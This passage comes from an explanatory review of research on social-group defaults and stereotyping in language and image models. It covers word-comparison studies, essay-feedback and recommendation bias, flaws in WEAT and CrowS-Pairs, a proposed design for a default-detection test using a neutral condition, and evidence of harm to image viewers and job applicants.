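| Nonbinary people | gender, identity, norms, expectations, androgynous |

In GPT-4's output, words such as "culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished several non-white groups, and the words that distinguished nonbinary people were largely about being nonbinary. The words for white people mostly described their eyes, hair and skin, but the full list also includes "privileges", so GPT-4 sometimes treated whiteness as a topic when the prompt named it.

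The contrast was clearer in ChatGPT. Its words for white people included "hiking", "golf", "finance" and "married", and its words for Black people included "resilience", "challenges", "racism" and "discrimination". These lists come from only two of the six prompts. For the other four, 67% to 100% of its answers seemed to be refusals, such as a statement that describing someone by race promotes stereotyping.

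Stories showed a similar pattern. In one, a white man named Jack, "an ordinary man", saves money and travels the world. In another, a Black woman named Delilah Washington pushes through her colleagues' prejudice to win a promotion. Either plot would be unremarkable by itself, but words like "determined" and "dreams" were typical of stories about marked groups, especially women of color.

Cheng and colleagues also removed pronouns and explicit group names from the personas and trained classifiers to recognize each group from the remaining words. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because always answering "no" would be right 93% of the time for one of 15 equally large groups.

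The researchers compared the models' personas with descriptions from an earlier study, in which Black and white Americans described themselves and also imagined being of the other race. In both sets of texts, they counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. The models used these words at a higher rate than the human writers did, but only favorable ones such as "tall" and "athletic", never ones like "lazy" or "violent". The human writers used a wider range of the listed words.

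The comparison also showed a weakness of fixed word lists. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes when describing white people than when describing Black people, because it often called white men tall and athletic. A fixed list would also miss "resilience", which Cheng and colleagues found mainly in personas of Black women and other women of color.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) found that people judged AI-written personas more stereotypical and more positive than human-written ones, though it compared only ten of each.

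### How praise can stereotype

None of the main distinguishing words in *Marked Personas* was negative. An automatic sentiment measure, scored from −1 to 1, gave GPT-4's personas an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93, so a filter for insults would have flagged almost nothing in them.

A compliment can still stereotype people if a model gives it to them because of their group. Describing one Asian woman after another as "petite", "silky" and "delicate" repeats an old image of Asian women as exotic and submissive. Routinely describing Black women as "strong" implies that they can be expected to endure hardship. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health, though that research didn't measure the effect of reading a model's personas.

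In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers may have encouraged these positive words to counter stereotypes. But calling only women independent implies that independence is worth mentioning in a woman and can be assumed in a man.

Naming a group can also make a model's portrayals of its members less varied. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions designed to suggest a race, describes research in which this pattern is called "algorithmic othering", where minority personas have conspicuous group markers but few other characteristics.

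Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested for this in five newer open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They had the models describe themselves as members of 15 groups and measured how much the descriptions within each group varied in meaning. This is the text counterpart of the self-similarity measure for images, and it doesn't require choosing an unmarked group. Descriptions of men were among the most varied, and descriptions of nonbinary people varied the least. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also varied less than those of other racial groups. The models sometimes switched languages. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

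Models stereotyped considerably less when the prompt indicated a person's group through a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", or through an interview in which the person stated their race and gender, than when it used a label such as "a Hispanic woman". The label may make the group seem like the point of the request rather than a background fact.

### Feedback on the same essay

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, applied the word-comparison method to a task in which race should hardly matter. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models to act as an English teacher and comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a supposed face on Mars. They then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "The student is Asian." Because the essays stayed the same, any systematic change in the comments must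 come from that sentence.

When the prompt said the student was Black rather than white, the comments contained more words like "powerful", "experience" and "systemic", and fewer like "evidence", "claim" and "grammar". Comments for Hispanic students mentioned family, culture and correct English more often. For girls, the models used "love" and "empathy" more, as in "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" The models more often advised white students to avoid the first person and add evidence.

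Tan and colleagues point out that teachers also tend to praise minority students more and criticize them less, sometimes for fear of seeming racist. A student who gets praise instead of criticism has less guidance for revising.

To measure the shift, the researchers took the 20 words most typical of each group and calculated what percentage of the words in the comments came from that list, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

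| Word list | No group named | Change when the prompt names that group | Change when it names "white" or "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.04% | +1.87 | +0.35 |
| Hispanic | 1.71% | +2.01 | +0.31 |
| Asian | 2.45% | +1.44 | +0.32 |
| Female | 6.08% | +0.58 | −0.35 |

Describing the student as Black in the prompt nearly tripled the share of words from the "Black" list. This increase is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same comments to choose the words and to measure them. Names alone, such as "Lakisha" or "Juan", had smaller and less consistent effects.

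The last column is more informative about defaults. If models already treated an unspecified student as white, adding "The student is White" should not change their comments. It changed them, but only 15% to 23% as much as naming the other group did. On these words, comments for an unspecified student resemble those for a white student, as a white default predicts. The small rise also suggests that any mention of race makes the models write a little more about identity.

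The evidence for a male default is weaker. Comments for a student whose gender was unspecified fell between those for boys and girls, and were only slightly closer to those for boys.

These lists would miss a rise in "evidence" or "claim" when the prompt names a white student, because they contain only words that were more common for the other group.

### Product recommendations

Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of the 15 groups in *Marked Personas*. They ran the request 15 times per group, for 225 responses. The words "body" (z = 3.81), "oil" (2.95) and "hair" (2.92) stood out in the recommendations for Black customers, and "cream", "tea" and "rice" stood out in those for Asian customers. The distinctive words for white customers included "headphones", "smartwatch"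 and "bottle". No word stood out for Latino customers.

These results fit the contrast between a group's supposed needs and products anyone might buy, but they are weaker evidence than the essay comments. The prompt included an instruction to explain why each product would suit the group's members, which is close to requesting group-specific choices. Some of those choices may be useful, since a product for tightly curled hair suits many Black customers better than an average shampoo.

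Several words also barely passed the threshold, such as "rice" at 2.00 and "smartphone" at 1.98. When researchers test many words, a few will pass by chance. The gender results are unusable because the paper's table and text contradict each other. The table lists words such as "shaver" and "coffee" for men and none for women, while the text lists words for women and none for men.

### Choosing the unmarked group in advance

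All these word comparisons require someone to decide beforehand which group is unmarked, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The formula can't show which group is unmarked, because swapping the two groups only changes the sign of δ. "Blonde" distinguishes white people from Asian people just as "petite" distinguishes Asian people from white people. A model with equally strong stereotypes about both groups and no default would still produce two lists of words, and the researcher would label one of them "marked".

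The choice also depends on the country. White and male may be reasonable starting points for English text from the United States, but they don't help a researcher studying caste in India.

Adding a prompt that names no group can show which group, if either, the unspecified person resembles. Suppose "heritage" occurs 20 times per 10,000 words when the prompt specifies an Asian person and twice when it specifies a white person. If it also occurs about twice when the prompt says only "a person", the unspecified person resembles the white one, at least on this word. If it occurs 11 times, halfway between the two rates, the unspecified person is no closer to one group than to the other.

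In the essay study, the models treated a student whose achievement was unspecified more like a low achiever than a high achiever. Tan and colleagues had expected the reverse, treating low achievement as marked and comparing it with students who exceeded the standards. Words typical of comments to low achievers, such as "spelling", "error" and "unclear", made up 10.6% of the comments when the prompt didn't mention achievement. That share rose by 2.4 percentage points when the prompt described a low achiever and fell by 4.3 points when it described a high achiever, perhaps because eighth-grade essays contain many mistakes, which would make the default comments closer to those for low achievers.

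In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) searched for the default instead of choosing it themselves. They gave five models 100 social situations, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation, and had each model write one character's reply. They then added labels for both characters and measured how much the reply's meaning changed from the unlabeled version. It changed least with the labels for a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born white man who was an atheist and a political centrist.

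That result supports the usual choice of white and male as the defaults. But a label may also change little because the model hardly responds to the word, as with "white" in CLIP. "Centrist", for instance, has little relevance to a conversation about a presentation.

Researchers can also let a model fill in the group. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set, including the person's race and gender. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white, and GPT-3.5 made 89% white. GPT-4o made 45% of them men, 26% women and 29% nonbinary, while GPT-3.5 made 91% women.

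The questionnaire answers came from a simulated group that was 79% female, so they may have hinted at gender. But both models received the same answers, so these alone can't explain the difference between the models. The results support treating white as the unmarked race in both models, but not treating men as the unmarked gender in GPT-3.5.

### Whose judgments a model matches

A model's default can also be a point of view. Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether a comment is offensive or an email is polite, and people disagree about such questions. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined whose answers a model's answers most resemble when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to take. They tested 23 open models on 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy.

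For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave the five answers with the answers from each group of raters. The distance between the two is the share of probability that would have to move to make them match, multiplied by the number of steps it must move. The score is

s = 1 − distance/4

so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

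On average, the models matched white raters better than Black raters, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The larger gap equals moving about 36% of the probability by one step. Gender made almost no difference, with average gaps below 0.01. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) had already found significant effects of race and age in GPT-4o and Claude. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, it found no effect of gender.

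The size of the racial gap is unreliable because many texts had only one Black rater. For example, a model might give each of the five answers a probability of 20%. If five white raters each choose a different answer, the score for white raters is 1. If the only Black rater chooses the lowest answer, the score for Black raters is 0.5, even if the two groups hold the same range of opinions.

Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for this by keeping one randomly chosen rater per group for each text. Most of the gap in the base models then disappeared. In the instruction-tuned models, the gap shrank but still favored white raters in every model. That direction is the reliable result, though on offensiveness only 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to white raters than to Black ones.

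A model that had learned the average opinion of a mostly white population would match white raters best, even without inferring anything about an individual reader. A close match with white raters therefore doesn't mean that the model treats the reader as white.

Telling instruction-tuned models which group's view to take often made their ratings match that group's less closely. When the prompt said that the rater was Black, the match with Black raters fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The models also exaggerated how far Black raters and women differed from the average rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but naming a Black rater raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but naming a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

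## How to design a test that detects a default

A test that only compares groups or roles with each other can miss a default completely. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), one of the best-known measures of bias in embeddings, has this weakness. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), which adapted the Implicit Association Test by replacing people's reaction times with cosine similarities.

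### What WEAT subtracts

WEAT needs two lists of target words, such as science words and arts words, and two lists of attribute words, such as words for men and words for women. For each target word w, researchers calculate how much more similar it is to the words for men (a) than to the words for women (b):

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

They then compare the two target lists:

d = (average s for science words − average s for arts words) / standard deviation of s over all target words

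Caliskan and colleagues found a large effect (d = 1.24) with eight science words, such as "physics" and "NASA", and eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "Shakespeare". The last two rows of the invented example below add 0.05 to every similarity to men.

| Words | Similarity to men | Similarity to women | Lean toward men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Arts | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
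| Science, shifted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Arts, shifted | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The shift leaves the difference between science and arts at 0.08, although all the words now lean male. It doesn't change the standard deviation either, so d stays the same. The published 1.24 is therefore equally compatible with a symmetrical stereotype and with a stereotype on top of a strong male default.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that d can be zero even when individual words lean toward one group. If every word leans male by the same amount, d is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. They also showed that d can't exceed 2 and that it reaches this maximum when the words within each list lean by the same amount. For example, d would be 2 if every science word leaned male by 0.04 and every arts word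 leaned female by 0.04. It would also be 2 if those leans were only 0.004, so d is a poor measure of the size of a bias.

A single-category test reports the lean of each list separately instead of subtracting one from the other. In the example, it would give 0.09 for science and 0.01 for arts after the shift. *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) used both kinds of test because WEAT's single figure doesn't show the lean of each list. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, applied a single-category test to widely used English embeddings and found that the words associated with men and women differed in frequency, part of speech and meaning.

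Word frequency can make embeddings look gender-biased even when the text has no bias. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) describes an experiment in which embeddings were trained on Wikipedia after all its words had been randomly shuffled to destroy any real associations. Common words still leaned male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. "Person" is almost certainly that common in Wikipedia, so a researcher who finds that it leans male should check whether equally common words unrelated to people lean male just as strongly.

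The frequency of the group words matters too. According to *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), WEAT can show a bias simply because one attribute word is more common than the other. This is often a minor problem for gender, since "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but it's more serious for race, where the labels differ greatly in frequency.

### Pairs without a neutral sentence

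Tests that swap one group for another usually have no neutral condition. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then change only the words that identify the group so that the sentence describes an advantaged one. One of the 1,508 pairs has "gross old people at the beach" in one sentence and "gross young people" in the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model favors the more stereotypical sentence, so an unbiased model should score 50%. BERT scored 60.5%, RoBERTa 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%.

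Suppose a model assigns the shared words in the two beach sentences a log-probability of −40 with "old" and −44 with "young". The model favors the stereotype, but these scores don't show which age it treats as the default when the sentence mentions only "gross people". If the shared words scored −44 in that neutral sentence, people of unspecified age would resemble the young people. If they scored −42, people of unspecified age would be halfway between young and old. The benchmark's result would be the same in both cases.

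The scoring method of Nangia and colleagues measures how probable the shared words are, given the words that name the group. This stops a common name like "John" from gaining an advantage over "Shaniqua", which is sensible in a test for stereotypes. But it also discards how likely the model is to name each group, which a test for defaults may need.

Some pairs are faulty even as tests for stereotypes. One matches "Mentally ill people love to torture people" with a sentence about white people, so it compares a disability with a race. Another contrasts "People from the Middle East" with "People from the Canada", and a model could score the first higher because it is grammatical. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues catalogued such problems in four paired benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, and found that it is often unclear what the benchmarks are supposed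 to measure. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still counts the paired design as a major strength of CrowS-Pairs. That judgment is reasonable for comparisons of two groups, if the pairs are sound.

### The minimum design

A test for a default needs at least four things:

- a neutral condition that names no group
- a condition for each group, including the one the researcher expects to be the default
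- the same surrounding words in every condition
- a measure of how the neutral condition relates to each group

MARB compares every descriptor against the same sentence without a descriptor. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez recommend this design partly because a paired test can compare only two groups at a time.

For two groups, A and B, a simple measure is

index = (x_B − x₀) / (x_B − x_A)

where x is any result that differs between the groups, such as how often a word appears, and x₀ is the result for the neutral condition. The index is 1 if the unspecified person resembles someone in A, 0 if they resemble someone in B, and 0.5 if they are halfway between. In the earlier example, where "heritage" occurs 20 times for an Asian person and twice for both a white person and "a person", the index for a white default is (20 − 2)/(20 − 2), or 1.

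Another advantage of this index is that researchers can compare it with a population share. If a share p of a model's neutral responses are about members of A, and the model writes about them just as it does when the prompt names their group, the index equals p.

The calculation fails when x_A and x_B are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also fail when the label itself changes the response. In the essay study, the share of words from the "Black" list rose by 1.87 points for a Black student and 0.35 for a white one, so the index for a white default is 1.87/(1.87 − 0.35), or 1.23, but a share can't exceed 1. Adding an irrelevant label, such as "left-handed", would show how much of the change comes from mentioning any personal detail.

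### Controls

Language models assign higher probabilities to common labels than to rare ones, and adding any label changes the length of the sentence. To control for these effects, researchers can choose labels of similar frequency and length, or insert unrelated adjectives of the same kind and compare the results. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) took the second approach to test whether models associate Chilean surnames with social class. Elite surnames are often unusual, so the study included ten elite surnames, ten common ones, and ten chosen only for their rarity. All eight models associated the elite surnames with high status more strongly than they did the rare ones, so rarity can't fully explain the association.

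When a label has several meanings, a test should also include a synonym, such as "Caucasian" for "white" or "heterosexual" for "straight". It should report results for each word separately, because an average can hide a label whose results differ from the rest. It should also use several neutral wordings and report those separately. GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew women for "someone" and men for "a human being", so a study that used only one of these phrases could have reported a female or a male default, depending on the phrase.

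If a test forces a model to guess, it should also include a version with "unknown" as an option. Abdullah X asked models to divide 100 points among levels of social status for each surname, then repeated the question and allowed them to answer that the surname didn't give enough information. Four of the eight models declined every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred a status for every elite surname but declined for all the common and rare ones. The forced version puts every model on the same scale, and the version with the "unknown" option shows which assumptions a model makes when it doesn't have to.

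When software classifies the results, people should check a sample from each condition without seeing the prompts. Its errors can look like a default if they favor one group, as the doubts about DeepFace's racial labels illustrate. Researchers also need to choose a comparison population in advance. They should draw many responses or read the probabilities directly, because taking only the most probable answer exaggerates the majority.

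Finally, the method should detect a known default, such as yellow for bananas. If it can't, its failure to find a default for people is weak evidence that none exists. A test for defaults should show that the model represents "a banana" as more similar to "a yellow banana" than to "a green banana". In a perplexity test, "green" may instead have lower perplexity than "yellow", which would confirm that the test measures what people mention, not what they picture.

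### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Whether "person" is closer to the words for one group | Whether the model infers that group from "person" |
| Entailment | Whether a sentence about "a person" implies one about a group member | Whether the model makes the same assumption when it writes |
| Label choice | Whose pictures fit "a person" better than a group label | Whether the group seems ordinary or its label is just weak |
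| Perplexity | How much a group label surprises the model | Whom the model has in mind when there is no label |
| Generation | Who appears when the request leaves the group open | Whether the cause is the training data, later training or the sampling method |
| Forced guess | Which group the model picks when it has to choose | Whether it would assume anything without being forced |

These tests can give different results for the same model. CLIP leaves out race mainly for white people, yet the artificial faces that best matched "a photo of a person" were those of Asian women. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can have one tendency without the other. A claim about a default should therefore specify the kind of test behind it.

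Standard measures of embedding bias can miss a change in the inferences that embeddings support from "person" to gendered nouns. Dawkins's correction for word embeddings reduced the error in these inferences, but the corrected embeddings scored almost exactly the same as before on four standard measures. For example, a classifier could still recover the gender associations of words with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.3% before the correction.

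### Whether internal measures predict behavior

Researchers often want to predict a model's behavior from its embeddings or internal activity because this would be quicker than testing every application. The evidence that this works is mixed. According to Abdullah X, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared internal measures with task performance across hundreds of trained models in 2021 and found no reliable correlation. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites later work in which a measure of a model's internal representations tracked the removal of bias better than WEAT did, so the choice of internal measure matters.

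Artificial test sentences may be part of the problem. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal representations scored a perfect 1.0 at separating swapped pairs, which differ only in the group mentioned. On realistic text they scored only 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Realistic text also varies in many other ways, which can make the group difference harder to detect.

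Another possible problem is that studies have used different measures for the two sides of the comparison. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure for both in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave four language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and calculated how much more often each model linked each occupation to "he" than to "she". They calculated this once from next-word probabilities and once from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

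This is good evidence that stereotypes about occupations persist under prompting, but it doesn't show whether defaults do too. Like WEAT, a correlation across occupations can't detect a uniform lean. It also misses changes in the strength of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias on ambiguous sentences was 38% when measured with next-word probabilities and 17% when measured with questions, although the ranking of occupations hardly changed. Both measures use the model's outputs, so the result doesn't show that embeddings would predict behavior equally well.

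The surname study found almost no connection between the models' associations and their decisions. Abdullah X had the models score applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname. In the forced test, Gemini 3.6 Flash linked elite surnames to high status with a probability 62 points higher than for common ones, but its scores for applicants were practically identical. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation was 0.07.

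In five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, a margin that Abdullah X had set in advance. The margin matters because a result that isn't statistically significant could mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. However, every application contained four kinds of relevant evidence. A default fills in missing information, so it would have had less influence here than in a task with incomplete applications.

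For now, a researcher who wants to know what a model does when a group goes unmentioned should test the model's behavior directly. Internal measures are more useful for finding where in the model a tendency arises, once a behavioral test has shown that it exists.

### A complete test for age

Disability is difficult to test because it is hard to name every group in the same way. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez point out that English often lacks established terms for people without a disability. Age is easier to test because "a 25-year-old adult" and "a 75-year-old adult" have the same form. CLIP and most of the image generators described earlier treat younger or middle-aged adults as the default, so it is worth testing whether a chat model does too.

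The hypothesis is that when a model writes about an adult of unstated age, the adult is under 50 more often than adults in the population are. Suppose 55% of adults in the chosen country are under 50. The researcher asks the model for short descriptions of an adult doing each of 20 everyday activities, such as cooking dinner or tending a garden, and leaves out jobs because they suggest an age. In an earlier survey, people rated ten of the activities as more typical of younger adults and ten as more typical of older ones.

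Each request comes in ten versions. Three are neutral ("an adult", "a grown-up" and "an adult individual"), six give an age (25, 35, 45, 55, 65 or 75), and one uses "a left-handed adult" to test whether an irrelevant label changes the result. With 30 responses to each version for every activity, the test produces 6,000 descriptions. Software deletes any stated ages, and readers who haven't seen the requests judge whether each person described is under 50, 50 or over, or of unclear age.

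The versions with a stated age show how accurately the readers judge age. Suppose they judge 80% of the adults aged 25 to 45 to be under 50, 20% of those aged 55 to 75, and 74% of those in the neutral versions. The index for a younger default is (0.20 − 0.74)/(0.20 − 0.80), or 0.90. So about 90% of the neutral descriptions resemble those of younger adults. The raw figure of 74% understates this because the readers make mistakes. A model that followed the population would have produced 53%.

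If readers can't assign an age group to most of the neutral descriptions but can for the others, the model is leaving age unspecified and the index doesn't apply. The researcher can then give the model a sentence with no clues to age, such as "An adult bought a bus ticket", and ask for the person's age group, once with "can't tell" as an option and once without. A preference that appears only when "can't tell" is unavailable is much weaker support for the hypothesis.

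The researcher can check the index on two cases with known answers. In the first, the researcher mixes descriptions of younger and older adults in a ratio of 55 to 45, removes the ages, and confirms that the index is near 0.55. The second uses the same procedure with "a banana", "a yellow banana" and "a green banana". Readers judge ripeness with the color words removed, and the index for yellow should be near 1.

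Before collecting any data, the researcher decides that an index below 0.65 is too close to the population share to count as a default. The results support the hypothesis if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.65 for all three neutral wordings, and if the index also exceeds 0.65 in each set of ten activities. They refute it if the whole interval lies below 0.65 for all three wordings. Any other result is inconclusive. The interval must reflect variation between activities, because 30 responses to the same request will resemble each other and can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

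Averaging over the two sets of activities prevents stereotypes from being mistaken for a default. A model with an index of 0.90 for the activities typical of younger adults and 0.20 for the others has strong stereotypes about age, but its average is 0.55, the same as the population share. If the interval around that average were narrow enough, the hypothesis would be wrong for that model.

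## When a default does harm and what can replace it

The argument that default categories do harm has four premises:

1. Models assume or produce certain social categories when the input leaves them open.
2. Those categories follow social standing, not only numbers.
3. People see the outputs or rely on them.
4. The outputs misdescribe people outside the default or put them at a disadvantage.

Defaults depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. In January 2026, Google's image generator responded to neutral prompts mostly with images of women, and OpenAI's mostly with images of men. This difference is a good reason to avoid sweeping claims about AI, but it doesn't excuse any one product, because people who use Gemini get Gemini's default. It also means that a correction designed for one model could make another worse.

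### Standing or numbers

Models may favor whoever appears most often in their training data, which is a simpler explanation than the second premise. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) checked this for Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. They classified the people in 10,000 images of "a photo of a person" and in 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the web collection behind the model. Men made up 65% of the generated people but only half of the sample, so frequency doesn't explain the male default, at least if the sample resembles what the model learned from. However, white people made up 47% of the generated people and 63% of the sample, whereas a default that followed social standing should have raised both the male and the white share.

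*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) offers better evidence that standing matters, though the evidence concerns an association between gender and age. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, yet women look younger in online images of occupations, so headcounts can't explain the gap. The gap was wider in occupations with higher status and higher earnings, but the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.11, which means standing accounts for about 1% of the variation.

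Gemini's preference for women and the mostly female characters in recent models' stories also count against the second premise, but the argument doesn't need it. If a system gets the same people wrong every time, they bear the errors whether the cause is prestige or statistics. A group's social standing still affects how much the errors matter, because a group that employers already overlook has more to lose.

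### What default images do to viewers

Experiments suggest that seeing a lopsided set of generated images can shift people's judgments about who is likely to hold a job. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly looked at six photographs (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterward, although each set of three images stayed on screen for only 1.5 seconds. For participants who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up replicated the result, but how long the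 shift lasts is unknown.

AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six pictures of workers in one profession, then asked what share of that profession in the United States was male or white. People who saw only men estimated a higher share of men than people who saw no pictures. Seeing only white people had no significant effect on the estimated white share, perhaps because participants already expected these jobs to be mostly white. More varied pictures lowered both estimates. Whether participants believed the pictures came from an AI or an artist made no difference.

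The researchers describe the lower estimates as reduced bias, but a lower estimate is an improvement only if the first one was too high. In the racially varied set, each picture showed someone from a different group, so a viewer who took it as a sample would conclude that a sixth of American chefs are white. The experiment is good evidence that pictures change beliefs, but weaker evidence that varied pictures make beliefs more accurate.

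The effect may be small in ordinary browsing. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans looked up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images reported gender associations that were 0.06 stronger, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those reported by people who searched for text. The images came from the web, not from an image generator.

Image generators also make people attractive by default. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators prompts that never mentioned appearance. Human raters compared images from 23 of the generators with photographs of real people and found the generated people more attractive for all 23. In a hiring experiment with 570 Americans, seeing very attractive generated faces led participants to rate real candidates as less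 hireable and less trustworthy, and to advance fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs did not have this effect.

Alvero and colleagues chose the generated faces for their high ratings, so typical outputs might have a smaller effect. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that real people lose something when they don't match a default.

None of the four studies tested pictures of "a person". Images of financial managers affect what viewers believe about that job, but it is unknown whether repeatedly seeing white faces for neutral prompts changes whom people regard as typical. Evidence is also missing on how the default affects viewers it leaves out. AlDahoul and his colleagues suggest that narrow portrayals could lower these viewers' self-esteem and sense of belonging, but the surveys didn't measure either.

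### From embeddings to later tasks

People also rely on models indirectly, through search and ranking systems that use the models' embeddings. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* examines whether associations in two versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2, carry over into search without further training. In one test, the researchers took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups and calculated how much closer each portrait was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 closest sentences, such as "This is the word happy," and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the words in them. Portraits with more negative associations retrieved less pleasant words. Across 114 similar analyses, the rank correlation averaged 0.83.

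Both numbers come from the same embeddings, so a high correlation was likely from the start. The researchers reply that the correlation varied considerably between groups, and they acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish causation. The link also seems to weaken once developers train a model further for a specific task. The paper cites work by Ryan Steed and colleagues, who found that reducing bias before such training did little to prevent discriminatory results afterward.

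These tests mostly measure pleasantness, not whether a group is treated as the default. Asian women had the most positive associations, well ahead of white men and women, which a simple preference for the default group wouldn't produce. But a default may explain why, when BLIP-2 searched for images by group label, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women but only 0.53 for white women. The researchers suggest that writers usually call white women just "women", so the model learned the longer phrase poorly. If so, being the unmarked group also puts white women at a small disadvantage, because searches that name them work less predictably.

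### A sound guess with lopsided errors

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, who created MARB, define bias as any systematic difference in how a model performs on different subsets of the data, and they don't regard biases as "necessarily and inherently harmful". A difference in how often models mention race can be a useful sign of social attitudes. But they think constantly pointing out what departs from the norm may encourage people to see marginalized groups as strange, which would be harmful even if every mention were true.

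A default can also be the best available guess. Suppose 70% of the people a system describes belong to group A and 30% to group B, and the system has no information about which group any individual belongs to.

| Method | Wrong overall | Wrong about A | Wrong about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Guess A 70% of the time | 42% | 30% | 70% |
| Leave it open | 0% | 0% | 0% |

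If a system must guess, always guessing the more common category, A, makes the fewest errors, but all of them concern B. The default can therefore be both accurate and unfair. The accuracy defense fails when the system can leave the category open, as it can in most English text. It also doesn't apply to a generated portrait of "a doctor", because the portrait isn't a guess about an actual doctor. Any harm there lies in the pattern across many portraits.

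### Portrayal and unequal treatment

Harm by portrayal concerns who appears, who gets a label, and what role they are shown in. In a 2023 study, Federico Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, for a disabled woman leading a meeting, and it produced a woman in a wheelchair watching someone else lead. Harm by unequal treatment occurs when someone gets a worse decision or worse service. Most research on defaults measures portrayal, but biased portrayal doesn't always lead to unequal treatment. The models in Abdullah X's study associated elite Chilean surnames with high status, yet the surnames had almost no effect on applicants' scores.

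In a 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write résumés for fictional applicants in 54 occupations. The model made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When it then scored the résumés, older applicants did better and older men did best, although young women scored above young men. An employer who used the model to write and score résumés could penalize a woman for a lack of experience that the model had made up.

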